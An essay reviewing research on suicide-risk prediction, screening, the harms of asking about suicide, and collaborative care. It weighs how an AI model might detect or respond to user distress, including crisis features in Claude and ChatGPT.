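Newer reviews have found much the same. *Machine learning algorithms and their predictive accuracy for suicide and self-harm* (Spittal, Guo and colleagues, 2025) pooled 53 studies covering 35 million records. The positive predictive values ranged from 6% for suicide to 17% for self-harm that led to hospital treatment. *Predicting suicidal behaviours using clinical instruments* (Carter, Milner and colleagues) reported 5.5% for suicide using pen-and-paper risk scales. The comparison is rough because the patients differed, but machine learning doesn't seem to have improved prediction much.

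In studies that followed a whole group of patients, the algorithms also missed more than half of those who went on to harm themselves or die by suicide. They caught 82% only in studies that compared people selected because they had these outcomes with people selected because they had not. Spittal and colleagues are wary of that design because researchers decide how common the outcome is in their sample, and often set it at half.

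A useful number here is the positive likelihood ratio, which is sensitivity divided by (1 − specificity). It measures how many times more often a test flags affected people than unaffected people. For the algorithms that Spittal and colleagues reviewed, it was between 6.5 and 9.9. They calculated what a ratio of 10 would mean for different groups over one year:

| Outcome and group | Base rate | Positive predictive value |
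|---|---|---|
| Suicide in the general population | 0.01% | 0.1% |
| Self-harm in the general population | 1.5% | 13% |
| Suicide after hospital treatment for self-harm | 2% | 17% |
| Further self-harm after hospital treatment for self-harm | 16% | 66% |

The users of a general-purpose assistant resemble the general population much more than they resemble patients leaving hospital. If software predicted their suicides as well as these algorithms do, about one flag in a thousand would be correct. By comparison, the hypothetical classifier with 90% sensitivity and 99% specificity has a likelihood ratio of 90. It could be that accurate only because it recognises what people have already written, which is much easier than predicting what they will do.

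Spittal and colleagues conclude that the algorithms are too inaccurate for screening or for deciding who gets treatment. They checked the algorithms against 12 principles for screening programmes, and the algorithms met one and partly met another. They want hospitals to assess the needs of everyone who comes in after self-harm, rather than sort patients by risk.

Seyedsalehi, Bailey and colleagues (2025) are more hopeful in *Prediction models for self-harm and suicide*. They point out that someone has to decide who gets scarce treatment, and that clinicians currently do this by subjective judgement alone. They found 167 models, of which researchers had tested only 14 on new groups of patients, and they think five of those predicted well. However, they rated every study that developed a model, and all but two of the tests on new patients, as at high risk of bias. These findings give little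 reason for optimism, but they suggest that some of the models' failures come from bad research and that better studies could fix them.

These models forecast an event in the coming months or years, while an assistant that asks how someone is holding up is asking about today. Distress today is far more common than a suicide attempt in the next 90 days, and the user can confirm or deny it immediately. The poor record of suicide prediction is therefore a strong argument against software that declares a user to be at high risk, but a much weaker argument against asking users how they are.

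### How likely must distress be before it is worth acting?

Whether seven wrong flags out of eight is acceptable depends on what the assistant does with a flag. Doctors rarely know for certain that a patient has a disease, so the standard approach in medicine is to set a threshold, the lowest probability of disease at which treatment is worth giving. *Should Malaria Treatment Be Guided by a Point of Care Rapid Test?*, which applies this approach to clinics in rural Burkina Faso, credits it to Pauker and Kassirer in 1975. The paper extends it to decisions other than treatment, such as whether to refer a patient to a higher level of care. It extends just as easily to deciding whether to ask a user about distress.

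Let p be the probability that a user is in distress. Let B be the net benefit of acting if the user is in distress, and H the net harm of acting if the user is fine. On average, acting gains p × B and loses (1 − p) × H. It is worth doing when the gain is larger than the loss, which works out as:

p > H / (H + B)

*Dual Processing Model for Medical Decision-Making* writes the same threshold as 1 / (1 + B/H), which shows that it depends only on the ratio of benefit (B) to harm (H).

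Suppose, using invented values, that a gentle question does 1 point of harm to a user who is fine, by briefly irritating them, and an average of 19 points of good to a user in distress. The threshold for asking is then 1 / (1 + 19), or 5%. An alert to a relative might do a suicidal user much more good, say 100 points. But a false alert might also do 100 points of harm, since it can frighten the relative and expose something private. The threshold for the alert is then 100 / (100 + 100), or 50%.

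A user flagged by the classifier with 99% specificity has a 12% chance of being suicidal. That chance is well above the threshold for asking the question, which has an expected value of about +1.4 points, but far below the threshold for the alert, which has an expected value of about −76. The flag therefore justifies the question but not the alert, even though the alert would do five times as much good if the flag were right.

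The alert is slightly harder to justify when the assistant could ask a question instead, because it must then be better than asking, not just better than doing nothing. This raises its threshold from 50% to 55%. A flag from the classifier with 99.9% specificity is right 57% of the time, so it would only just pass. Asking also provides information. If the user replies that they have been thinking about ending their life, the probability rises sharply, and a stronger step that was unreasonable before may become reasonable.

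*Suicide risk assessment tools and prediction models*, a reply to critics of suicide prediction, cites an economic analysis of American primary care. The analysis found that a safety plan and a phone call were cost-effective if at least 0.8% of the flagged patients would otherwise attempt suicide. The figure was 1.7% for cognitive behavioural therapy, which uses more resources. A predictive value of 5% is well above both thresholds, which helps explain why some researchers want to use these models while others call them useless. But the analysis measures value for money and assumes that the intervention works. This isn't guaranteed, since a brief online course was associated with more suicide attempts in the American trial.

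OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes an optional alert for adults, with several features that make sense under this rule. The user names a friend or relative in advance. If automated monitoring detects a serious concern about self-harm, ChatGPT first tells the user that it may notify this person. Trained staff then review the situation before any notice goes out, and the notice contains no details of the chat. The user's agreement and the missing details lower H, while the human review should raise p. OpenAI admits that a notice may still not always reflect exactly what someone is experiencing.

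Being cautious about alerts also means missing people. The Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* (2026) tested the alerts that go to parents. Its testers explicitly discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm and disordered eating on more than a dozen new accounts linked to a parent's, and received no alerts. Tech Times UK's *ChatGPT's Teen Safety Test Triggered Just Two Parent Alerts Across 450 Prompts* (2026) reports that OpenAI disputed the findings and defended its account-linking process. Either a very high threshold or a broken system would produce this result, and we can't tell which from the number of alerts alone.

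The values of H and B may also change with the probability of distress. The original threshold model treated probabilities and outcomes as independent, but *The threshold model revisited* covers cases where they are not. Even if neither person were distressed, a question about mood would probably puzzle or annoy someone who wanted a spreadsheet formula more than someone who had just mentioned losing a job. A strong cue would then strengthen the case for asking by both raising p and lowering H.

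One objection to the example is that a 5% threshold justifies too much questioning. In the Canadian estimate, 11% of patients are depressed before anyone has asked them anything, so doctors following the rule would question every patient. Part of the answer is that the tenth question in a year is likely to annoy a user who is fine more than the first did, and it is less likely to help someone who has already brushed off nine.

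The larger problem is B, because the 19 points were made up and the trials behind the Canadian recommendation did not establish that routine questionnaires help depressed patients at all. If asking does nothing for people in distress, B is zero, the threshold is 100%, and the question isn't justified however strongly the assistant suspects distress. If asking helps a distressed user only as much as it bothers one who is fine, the threshold for a gentle question is 50%, the same as for the alert.

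## Can the question itself do harm?

A question about mood may only briefly irritate a user who is fine, but many people, including some doctors, fear that asking about suicide can plant the idea. Dazzi, Gribble and colleagues (2014), in *Does asking about suicide and related behaviours induce suicidal ideation?*, cite a survey of 170 German primary care physicians in which 23% said they would not assess suicide risk in depressed elderly patients in case it encouraged suicidal thoughts. In a survey of 103 English general practitioners, a third believed that such questions could induce thoughts of self-harm.

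### Does asking plant the idea?

Gould, Marrocco and colleagues (2005), in *Evaluating iatrogenic risk of youth suicide screening programs*, tested this on 2,342 students at six high schools in New York State. The students filled in two surveys, two days apart. The researchers randomised whole classes, so that only half the students were asked about suicide in the first survey. The second survey asked all of them about suicidal thoughts.

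Students who were asked about suicide in the first survey and those who were not had almost the same distress scores on a mood questionnaire, both straight after that survey (5.5 and 5.1) and two days later (4.3 and 3.9). In the second survey, 4.7% of the students who had already been asked about suicide reported suicidal thoughts, compared with 3.9% of the others, a difference that chance could easily produce (P = 0.49).

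Among the most vulnerable students, the results were the opposite of what people fear. Depressed students who got the suicide questions were less distressed afterwards than depressed students who did not, and students with a past suicide attempt were less suicidal if they got the questions. According to Psychiatry Online, 18.9% of the depressed students who got the questions reported suicidal thoughts, against 23.8% of those who didn't. Gould suggested that the question may have come as a relief, but that is a guess based on subgroups of one trial. Later writers have overstated the findings. Dazzi and colleagues, for example, report lower distress in all the students who got the questions, but the trial found it only in the depressed ones.

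In *Impact of screening for risk of suicide*, Crawford and colleagues (2011) ran a small trial with depressed British patients to test whether asking about suicide could do harm. One group answered questions about suicide, and the control group answered questions about health and lifestyle. At follow-up, the odds of feeling that life was not worth living were 12% lower in the group asked about suicide, with a confidence interval from 34% lower to 18% higher.

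Several reviews cover this research, and they must share many of the same studies because the field is small. Dazzi and colleagues found 13 papers, none of which showed a statistically significant increase in suicidal thoughts. DeCou and Schumann (2017), in *On the Iatrogenic Risk of Assessing Suicidality*, also found 13, and their pooled results showed no significant harm. Polihronis and colleagues (2022), in *What's the harm in asking?*, pooled eight studies that compared people who were asked the questions with people who weren't, and found no significant effect on suicidal behaviour, self-injury or distress. They still want more good trials before anyone treats the matter as settled.

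Blades, Stritzke and colleagues (2018), in *The benefits and risks of asking research participants about suicide*, reported benefits. Across 18 studies, suicidal thoughts fell by 0.13 standard deviations, and the odds of suicidal behaviour were 29% lower. I would not rely on either number, especially the first.

The Mental Elf's *Asking about suicide does not cause harm, in fact it may help* breaks the results down by type of study. The fall in suicidal thoughts appeared only in comparisons of the same people before and after. Seven samples with a control group, totalling 7,398 people, showed no effect on suicidal thoughts. Comparisons with a control group showed a drop in suicidal behaviour, but the review covered information and discussions about suicide as well as questions. A reduction in attempts after a school prevention programme, for example, is little evidence about the effect of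 a single question.

These studies are good evidence that asking directly about suicide doesn't commonly make people suicidal, but they can't rule out a rare harm. By a rough calculation from the percentages in the Gould trial, the questions could have lowered the share of students with suicidal thoughts by as much as 0.8 percentage points or raised it by as much as 2.4. A rise of 0.1 points would be too small to detect in a trial of that size, yet it would mean 1,000 more people with suicidal thoughts for every million asked. Detecting it would take a trial with more than a million participants, and only something like a widely used assistant could reach that many people.

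*Suicidal ideation and research ethics committees*, a letter replying to Dazzi and colleagues, raises the related objection that nobody can rule out a particular participant dying by suicide after answering such questions. That is true, but not asking could have the same result.

### Questions that keep coming

An assistant could ask every week or every day. The closest evidence on repeated asking comes from studies that send people short surveys on their phones. *Asking preadolescents about suicide* (2026) followed 192 children aged 8 to 12 for a year, sending them questions by text or email. Children who had ever had suicidal thoughts or behaviour got the questions weekly, and the others got them monthly. "Yes" answers did not become more common in either group, but the study had no comparison group that got no questions.

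Average mood can stay the same even when some people get worse. Kivelä, Fiß and colleagues (2023) sent four surveys a day for three weeks to 82 people who already had suicidal thoughts (*Examination of Acceptability, Feasibility, and Iatrogenic Effects of Ecological Momentary Assessment*). Participants' mood ratings showed no overall change. Afterwards, 69% called the experience positive, but 22% said it had worsened their mood and 18% said it had affected their suicidal thoughts. People with more severe symptoms, the ones an assistant would most need to reach, were more likely to report a bad reaction.

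For *Qualitative content analysis of reactivity effects and feasibility of ecological momentary assessments* (2026), Spangenberg, Spahn and colleagues interviewed 16 German patients who had left psychiatric hospital after a suicide attempt or crisis. Some said the assessment prompts had occasionally triggered or intensified suicidal thoughts, but none said the prompts had led them to act. Patients also doubted they would be able or willing to answer during an acute crisis.

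Researchers often don't check for such reactions. Astill Wright, Monk-Cunliffe and colleagues, in *Adverse Events of Mood Monitoring and Ambulatory Assessment*, reviewed 77 studies of mood monitoring in people with depression or bipolar disorder. Only 15 reported on adverse events. In those 15, mood worsened in about 2% of participants, and 4% had more stress or burden. The review could not establish whether the monitoring caused these changes.

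The German patients had volunteered, and the researchers warned them that the surveys might be a burden, gave them a card with emergency numbers and told them they could stop at any time. The Mental Elf notes that every study in the Blades review had ethics approval and probably had safeguards, and that studies without safeguards might have different results. Someone who asks an assistant for a spreadsheet formula has not agreed to questions about suicide. There seems to be no trial in which a general-purpose assistant asks users about suicide, unprompted, while helping them with another task.

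When a whole class gets the same survey, no student has reason to think a teacher has singled them out. But a user who is asked about suicide after mentioning a lost job may wonder what they wrote to prompt the question. Asking only after a cue therefore has a drawback, because users are more likely to feel that the question is a judgment about them.

### What a wrong flag can lead to

Asking about distress could do harm through what follows the question. The Canadian Task Force on Preventive Health Care (2025) searched for evidence of four kinds of harm from depression screening: false positives, overdiagnosis or overtreatment, labelling or stigma, and the harms of treatment itself. None of the three trials it included measured the first three. On treatment, the heart trial found little or no difference in harms that antidepressants might have caused, and the Hong Kong trial of new mothers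 reported no adverse events, a result in which the panel has very little confidence. The trials hardly measured these four kinds of harm, so they don't show that the harms are small.

A careful assessment can correct a false positive, but it can still end in overdiagnosis, which *Psychiatric diagnosis on the edge* (Vitiello, Mykletun and colleagues, 2026) defines as a diagnosis that does the person more harm than good. Overdiagnosis is most likely when symptoms are mild, so it is a particular risk for the "border-line" people whom Wilson and Jungner worried about.

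Most of the evidence Vitiello and colleagues discuss is about attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) in children. In Norway, the rate of new diagnoses varied about tenfold between the areas that different clinics served, while the rate of symptoms in the population barely varied, which suggests that diagnosis depends heavily on the clinician. In an American study, teachers later rated the behavior of children with mild symptoms who got a diagnosis and medication as worse than that of similar children who got neither. But the diagnosed children may have differed from the others in ways the study did not account for, and Vitiello and colleagues caution that the result may apply only to mild ADHD.

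Labels can also help. Vitiello and colleagues write that a diagnosis can bring relief, a sense of control and hope of recovery, or hopelessness and stigma, and that a lot depends on how the clinician explains it. Haslam and Tse (2025), in *Public awareness of mental illness*, describe a study in which young adults who had labelled themselves as depressed felt less control over their condition and coped with it less well than equally depressed people who had not. The label may have discouraged them, or people who were coping badly may have been more likely to adopt it.

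Needless treatment has its own risks. O'Connor's *Screening for depression, anxiety, and suicide risk in adults* reports that newer antidepressants raised the odds of a suicide attempt by about half in trials with 40,857 participants, though fewer than 1% of people in either the drug or the placebo group made an attempt. Someone with depression may accept that small risk because the drug is likely to help, but a person who was never depressed takes the same risk without that benefit.

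Lisa Lloyd, a clinical psychologist in the English service for children and adolescents, writes in The Mental Elf's *Mental health awareness* that people whom a service turns away may feel rejected and be less likely to seek help again. An assistant that urged mildly unhappy users to see a specialist could expose some of them to this rejection. It would also lower the base rate of illness among the people clinics see. *How spreading mental health information can be (un‐) helpful*, a 2025 editorial, points out that a lower base rate makes more of the clinics' diagnoses wrong.

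### Reading ordinary distress as illness

In 2023, the psychologists Lucy Foulkes and Jack Andrews proposed that efforts to raise awareness of mental health might be increasing the number of people who report problems. They called this the prevalence inflation hypothesis. In *Clarifying the evidence and our position on universal school‐based mental health interventions*, Andrews and Foulkes (2026) restate the two ways this could happen. Some people recognise and report real symptoms they would previously have kept to themselves, which is good. Others start to report milder distress as a symptom of a disorder. According to the hypothesis, this mislabelling can also become self-fulfilling. A person who decides that their nerves are an anxiety disorder may start avoiding whatever makes them nervous, which tends to make anxiety worse.

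Sandra, Segal and colleagues (2025) tested part of this in *Inform and do no harm*. They randomised 215 healthy young adults, none of whom had scored high on an ADHD questionnaire, to workshops on ADHD or on sleep. The ADHD workshop described symptoms, showed a video of a well-known advocate and ended with a writing exercise in which participants considered whether they might have the condition. Before the workshop, 28% of the ADHD group gave the statement "I believe I have ADHD" a score of 3 or more out of 5. That share rose to 58% afterwards and was still 52% a week later. In the sleep group it stayed at around 30%.

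The change is smaller than those percentages suggest, because 3 is the midpoint of the scale and many of these people may have gone only from "no" to "maybe". Their reported symptoms did not increase, so the trial supports the first half of the mistake but not the self-fulfilling half. Other research that Sandra and colleagues cite is mixed on symptoms, though people who had read about the dangers of loneliness felt worse after time alone than people with a more positive view of it.

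A third group in the same trial first heard a ten-minute explanation of how expecting symptoms can lead healthy people to notice and misread them. Their belief that they might have ADHD rose only half as much, and after a week it was no different from the sleep group's. So what is said around a question may matter as much as the question. An assistant that tells a tired user that a bad fortnight is common and usually not an illness might avoid some of the harm.

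The school trials are the evidence people cite most often. MYRIAD, a large British trial, tested mindfulness lessons, and WISE Teens, an Australian trial, tested lessons based on dialectical behaviour therapy, which teaches people to manage strong emotions. Neither programme improved students' mental health overall, and some students did worse. MYRIAD's students as a whole ended up much like those who had ordinary lessons, so Becker's Behavioral Health's *How much mental health awareness is too much?* overstates the British result when it reports that students in British and Australian programmes had worse outcomes.

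Trials other than those two have also had bad results. Andrews and Foulkes report that about 9% of the group programmes in their review had at least one negative effect, as did a third of the programmes in high-quality studies. They caution that a negative effect may be too small to count as harm, and that students may only have become readier to report feelings they already had. They also object when critics treat the school trials as the proof they offer for prevalence inflation, because their case against the lessons doesn't depend on that hypothesis.

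Those critics, Bonell and colleagues, argue that a tiny benefit per student adds up across a population. Someone could make the same argument about an assistant with hundreds of millions of users. Andrews and Foulkes reply that the argument works only if the average effect is reliably positive, and the long-term effects they cite, 0.07 standard deviations for depression and 0.09 for anxiety, could both be zero. They had already argued for help aimed at the students who need it in *Where to next for universal school-based mental health interventions?*. *Do good*, a reply to an earlier article by Foulkes and a colleague, defends lessons for everyone on the grounds that most young people with a mental illness get no treatment.

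These findings are hard to apply to a single question. The school programmes were courses that taught teenagers ideas and exercises from therapy, in class, whether or not they wanted them. Asking "How are you holding up?" doesn't teach any of that. The comparison is closer if an assistant checks on users every week, uses clinical words for their moods, or tells them that their messages suggest depression. It is closest for teenagers, who were the subjects of the school trials.

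### Helplines and the police

No trial seems to have measured how distressed people react to a helpline number they didn't ask for. The German patients got daily reminders of emergency numbers for three weeks, but the reminders came with the surveys, so nobody can separate their effects. Sandra and colleagues cite research in which warnings about upsetting content made people more anxious before they saw it, but those warnings are only loosely comparable to helpline messages. Some chatbot users complain about being given helpline numbers. It is plausible that a person who has just confided something takes the number as a polite way of ending the conversation, and equally plausible that another person saves it and calls a week later. We can't tell from complaints alone how many people react in each way.

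A police welfare check, in which officers visit someone because another person fears for their safety, can do far more damage. Medical Economics' *USPSTF primary care should screen adults for depression anxiety disorders* reports a warning that responses by armed officers can be especially dangerous for people from racial and ethnic minorities. It gives no rate of injury or death, and the Canadian panel's list of harms doesn't mention the police. Without a rate, nobody can sensibly estimate the harm of a false alert. But an apology can mend a frightened relative's mistake in a way that it can't mend a shooting, so a company that sends police to users should need much stronger evidence of danger than one that messages a friend the user has chosen.

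The harms differ so much between acts that "asking" and "intervening" are too broad to judge as single things:

| Act | Main harm to fear | State of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Silent detection | None from a question, since the user sees nothing; harm comes from whatever the flag sets off | Depends on the next act |
| Acknowledging stress | Sounding patronising | Untested, probably slight |
| An open question | Irritation, or worry about what prompted it | Untested in assistants |
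| A direct question about suicide | Distress in a minority, especially people with severe symptoms | No average increase in suicidal thoughts among study participants |
| A questionnaire with a score | A wrong label, then needless referral or treatment | Screening trials barely measured it |
| Regular check-ins | Burden, and reading ordinary moods as symptoms | Indirect and mixed |
| A helpline referral | Feeling dismissed after confiding something | No trials |
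| Alerting a relative | Fright, and loss of privacy | No trials |
| Alerting the police | Injury or death | Warnings, but no rate |

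## What must stand behind the question?

Even a harmless question can be useless. Someone who has felt hopeless for months gains little from being correctly identified as distressed unless that leads to treatment, or at least to a conversation that helps in itself.

The US Preventive Services Task Force (USPSTF) once made access to care an explicit condition of screening for depression. Its *Screening for Depression in Adults* (2016), which the 2023 recommendation replaced, advised screening every adult "with adequate systems in place" for diagnosis, treatment and follow-up. A reviewer for NEJM Journal Watch called the quoted words the operative phrase.

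The panel also described the systems used in trials. In the most basic one that worked, a nurse told doctors about positive results and gave them a procedure for referring patients to therapy. The most elaborate included staff training, visits to a nurse specialist, a therapist trained in cognitive behavioural therapy and lower fees for patients who took up therapy. Even the basic system made a particular person responsible for acting on the result, which a link at the bottom of a chat does not do.

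One Dutch trial suggests that screening can leave people worse off when the system behind it is weak. Older adults in the screening programme did worse than those outside it. Those in the programme had to go elsewhere for treatment, and only 19% took it up. The panel doubted the result because the patients in the programme seem to have been sicker from the start.

### Collaborative care

Collaborative care is a more thorough system, developed at the University of Washington. AIMS Center's *About Collaborative Care* describes how it works:

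1. The clinic screens patients routinely with a questionnaire such as the PHQ-9.
2. When a patient screens positive, the primary care doctor makes a diagnosis and, if it seems appropriate, recommends the programme.
3. The doctor puts the patient in touch with a care manager who works in the same clinic.
4. The care manager provides brief therapy, keeps in contact, repeats the questionnaire to track progress and records the scores in a register of all the programme's patients.
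5. Every week, the care manager and a psychiatrist go through the patients who are not improving. The psychiatrist recommends changes without meeting them.
6. The doctor and care manager adjust the treatment.

Screening is one of the six steps. The register matters because it lets the care manager notice when a patient has stopped improving, even if the patient doesn't complain.

This approach works moderately well. *Impact of telephone delivered case-management on the effectiveness of collaborative care* pooled 103 comparisons and found that collaborative care reduced depressive symptoms by 0.30 standard deviations more than usual care did. Programmes did about as well when care managers worked by telephone as when they met patients in person.

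These trials test how clinics organise treatment, not necessarily screening. In *Clinical effectiveness of collaborative care for depression in UK primary care (CADET)*, for example, researchers found their 581 patients by searching medical records for people with depression. Care managers, supervised by mental health specialists, then contacted the patients assigned to collaborative care 6 to 12 times over 14 weeks.

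Few clinics do all this. Psychiatric News' *Researchers Pinpoint Key Component of Collaborative Care Model for Depression* (2025) quotes Hannah Schillok and colleagues as saying that collaborative care remains rare, mainly because resources are limited and nobody is sure which parts matter. Their own analysis suggests that following a therapy manual and involving family or other carers do.

### Screening with and without follow-up calls

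The ED-SAFE study compared screening for suicide risk with and without follow-up. Miller, Camargo and colleagues (2017), in *Suicide Prevention in an Emergency Department Population*, followed 1,376 adults at eight American emergency departments who had attempted suicide or had suicidal thoughts in the week before their visit. Between 2010 and 2013, each department first gave its usual care, then screened every patient for suicide risk, and finally added an intervention to the screening.

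In the intervention, a doctor assessed the patient's risk a second time, a nurse gave the patient a safety plan to fill in, and an adviser then made phone calls for up to a year. Patients could get up to seven calls of 10 to 20 minutes, and a relative or friend could get up to four. Nearly all the advisers were psychologists.

| Phase | Patients | Attempted suicide within a year |
|---|---|---|
| Usual care | 497 | 23% |
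| Screening | 377 | 22% |
| Screening and intervention | 502 | 18% |

Screening alone made no detectable difference. With the intervention, about one fewer patient in 20 attempted suicide than with usual care. The total number of attempts was also lower, but the evidence for this is borderline (rate ratio 0.72, confidence interval 0.52 to 1.00). Miller and colleagues adjusted for differences between patients but did not randomise them, so other changes between the phases could have affected the results.

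The benefit probably came from the calls. Records showed that doctors used the study's standard second assessment with only 17 of the 502 patients. Only 37% of the patients who took the first call remembered getting a written safety plan. But 61% of all patients in the intervention phase completed at least one call, and half of those completed six or more.

ED-SAFE is better evidence that follow-up helps people known to be at risk than that identifying more of them does not help. Screening did identify more people at risk, according to *Preventing Suicide in the Emergency Department*, a summary by the Suicide Prevention Resource Center. But ED-SAFE enrolled people only if their records already mentioned self-harm or suicidal thoughts. The usual-care phase therefore left out the patients whom staff missed, who are the people screening is meant to help.

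*Comparing the Acceptability and Quality of Intervention Modalities for Suicidality* also describes the programme as resource-intensive and difficult for hospitals to sustain without research support.

### An online test with no care attached

The closest existing experiment to an assistant that screens its users is a German trial, reported in *The efficacy of automated feedback after internet-based depression screening (DISCOVER)* (Kohlmann, Sikorski and colleagues, 2024). In the trial, 4,878 people completed the PHQ-9 online, and the researchers randomised the 1,178 who scored 10 or more and had no recent diagnosis of depression or treatment for it.

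The first group saw only a thank-you message. The second saw a page with their result, advice to consult a professional, a link to book an appointment, and information about depression and its treatment. The third saw a version of that page tailored to their symptoms, health insurance, local area and treatment preferences. No clinician contacted anyone to arrange care.

Sikorski (2025), in *Benefits and harms of internet-based depression screening followed by automated feedback*, gives the results after six months:

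| | No result shown | Standard page | Tailored page |
|---|---|---|---|
| People randomised | 391 | 393 | 394 |
| Average fall in PHQ-9 score | 3.4 | 3.5 | 3.7 |
| Sought help from a professional | 41% | 45% | 49% |
| Started therapy or antidepressants | 25% | 29% | 28% |

None of the differences between the groups was statistically significant. The depression scores are so close that showing people their result almost certainly had no important effect on depression. The effect on seeking help is less clear. By a rough calculation from Sikorski's numbers, the tailored page could have made no difference or raised the share who sought help by as much as 15 percentage points. Even if more people sought help, the share who started treatment barely differed between the groups. *Automated Feedback After Internet-Based Depression Screening* (Kreis, König and colleagues, 2025) also found no significant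 effect on costs or quality of life.

The standard page may also have done some harm. *Potential Harms of Feedback After Web-Based Depression Screening* (Sikorski, Löwe and colleagues, 2025) found that after one month, 12.3% of those who saw the standard page reported more frequent suicidal thoughts than at the start, compared with 8.1% of those who saw the tailored page and 6.4% of those who saw no result. By six months the groups no longer differed significantly. The one-month difference could easily be due to chance, because it was one of several outcomes in an analysis that the researchers planned after the trial had begun.

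If the effect is real, it doesn't contradict the finding that asking about suicide is generally safe, because all three groups answered the same questions, including the one about suicidal thoughts. They differed only in what the software showed them afterwards. Anyone who reported frequent suicidal thoughts also saw urgent advice on where to get help, whichever group they were in, so the trial can't show whether that advice helped.

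In several ways, DISCOVER resembles an assistant that screens its users. It reached people outside the health system, software tested and advised them, and each person decided whether to act on the advice. The researchers had advertised a study of stress and wellbeing, so the participants had not signed up to find out whether they were depressed. But German health insurance covers therapy and antidepressants, and many of an assistant's users live in places where a link to treatment would help less.

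However, the participants had agreed to answer questions about their wellbeing, unlike someone who asks an assistant for a spreadsheet formula. They were also unusually aware of their condition, since 86% already thought they might be depressed. Most of them therefore learned little from the result, which might matter more to someone who had never considered the possibility.

The trial also can't measure the effect of being asked, because everyone was asked. Sikorski reports interviews with 26 participants, some of whom said the questions themselves had made them recognise symptoms they had been denying or playing down. If the questions alone sent people to a doctor, they did so in all three groups, so comparing the groups would not reveal the effect.

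### What Claude and ChatGPT can offer

Anthropic and OpenAI offer something between the DISCOVER page and the ED-SAFE calls. Anthropic runs a classifier that checks conversations with Claude for possible suicidal thoughts and for fiction about suicide or self-harm. When it detects either, a banner lists crisis services for the user's country. The listings come from ThroughLine, an organisation that keeps a directory of helplines in more than 170 countries.

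Anthropic's *Crisis Helpline Support in Claude* says that a user who dismisses the banner won't see it again for about two hours. The company says it would rather offer support to someone who doesn't need it than miss someone who does. That is reasonable for a banner, which is easy to ignore.

The banner may also link to a safety plan from Koko, a non-profit. The user takes about five minutes to write down their warning signs, what helps them cope, whom they could contact and how to make their surroundings safer. Anthropic sends nothing from the conversation to Koko or to the helplines. This protects the user's privacy, but users who call have to explain everything again, and nobody will notice if a user doesn't call.

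In ED-SAFE, a safety plan came with a year of phone calls. The study doesn't show that a plan would work without them.

OpenAI's Trusted Contact goes further, because it can bring in another person. OpenAI launched it in May 2026, and OpenAI's *Trusted contacts in ChatGPT* gives further details:

1. An adult user chooses one other adult in the settings.
2. That person gets an invitation and has a week to accept. Nothing happens unless they do.
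3. Automated monitoring looks for talk of suicide that suggests a serious safety concern.
4. If it finds some, ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify the contact. It also encourages the user to get in touch with that person first and suggests ways to start the conversation.
5. Trained staff review the case. OpenAI aims to do this in under an hour.
6. If they agree that the concern is serious, the contact receives a short message saying that the user discussed suicide in a worrying way and asking them to check in. It includes no part of the chat.

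OpenAI stresses that the feature is not an emergency service and that the contact may not be available. Work and school accounts also don't have the feature. Talk of suicide triggers it, so it would do nothing for a user who never mentions suicide.

Many users may not know the feature exists. In NPR's *ChatGPT has a feature to help those in crisis* (September 2026), Rhitu Chatterjee reports that she, her editor and several other users had never received a prompt about it. A colleague then opened a new account and saw no mention of it during set-up. When she asked about it by voice, ChatGPT first suggested that she was thinking of another app.

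A spokesperson told NPR that the feature does not yet work with voice, and that ChatGPT "may" suggest it to people who type about suicidal thoughts. The company reported "good adoption" but gave no numbers.

Suggesting it then is late, because the contact still has to accept the invitation. Ursula Whiteside, a psychologist who runs a suicide prevention charity, held focus groups with people who had experienced suicidal thoughts or survived an attempt. Participants wanted to be able to choose someone in advance, while they were thinking clearly. Holly Wilcox, who directs a suicide prevention centre at Johns Hopkins University, would offer the feature to all users before any emergency. This seems right, and it would also mean ChatGPT wouldn't need to guess who is in distress.

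### Sophie Rottenberg

Better detection doesn't help if the person it identifies never reaches anyone who can help. NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) describes Sophie Rottenberg, a 29-year-old American who died by suicide in February 2025. For months she had confided in a ChatGPT "therapist" called Harry, in conversations that run to nearly 1,800 pages. She also had a human therapist, who did not know she was suicidal, and her parents and best friend did not know how bad things were.

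ChatGPT did recommend the American crisis line, 988, but nobody knows whether she contacted it. She had described her distress at length, so the assistant did not need to look for hidden distress. She also had a professional to turn to, but nothing connected that professional with what she had told ChatGPT.

Trusted Contact might have provided one if it had existed and she had signed up, but she might have declined. Jennifer Lockman, who runs a suicide prevention clinic at the University of Alabama, told NPR that people who think seriously about suicide often believe they are a burden to others. A person who believes that has a strong reason not to name a contact.

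### How much help is available?

Anthropic warns users that they sometimes have to wait for a helpline when demand is high, and suggests that they try another helpline or fill in the safety plan in the meantime. It does not say how long people usually wait, or how many of those who see the banner then contact anyone.

Treatment is harder to get than a helpline. In a 15-country survey cited by Sikorski, fewer than half of adults with major depression had seen any health specialist, and only about 10% had received evidence-based care. Some of those who went without treatment did not want it or did not realise they were ill. Still, health systems that treat so few of the people who already need care are unlikely to have room for millions more.

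About 1.35 million people a week show ChatGPT explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. If each person got the seven calls planned in ED-SAFE, and each call took 15 minutes, the calls for a single week's group would take about 2.4 million hours. That is a year's work for almost 1,600 people who each spend 1,500 hours a year on the phone. This rough estimate leaves out missed calls, notes and supervision.

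False alarms would take nearly as much time. A classifier with 99% specificity would wrongly flag about 9 million users that week, and one 15-minute call to each of them to confirm they were fine would take another 2.25 million hours. The Canadian panel's worry about using up scarce staff time is much more serious at this scale than in a clinic.

### Can the conversation itself be the follow-up?

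On one view, the assistant provides some of the follow-up itself, with no waiting list. The DISCOVER participants got a single page of text. An assistant can also ask what has stopped the user from seeing a doctor, help write the email asking for an appointment and, if it remembers earlier chats, ask the following week how the appointment went.

Much of a care manager's work does consist of talking:

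| Part of collaborative care | Could an assistant do it? |
|---|---|
| Repeating the questionnaire | Yes, if the user agrees |
| Brief therapy | Partly, by guiding the user through exercises |
| Keeping in contact | Only if the user comes back or allows reminders |
| Diagnosis and prescriptions | No, this needs a clinician |
| Noticing that treatment isn't working | Partly, but no psychiatrist reviews the case |
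| Involving family | Only if the user arranges it |

The evidence on telephone care suggests that the helper does not have to be in the same room. Schillok and colleagues' finding about therapy that follows a manual is also encouraging, since software can follow a manual. Sikorski cites a meta-analysis in which mostly self-guided digital treatments had moderate effects on depression. But people who use these treatments have usually decided that they want treatment, so the effect could be much smaller for someone who came for help with code.

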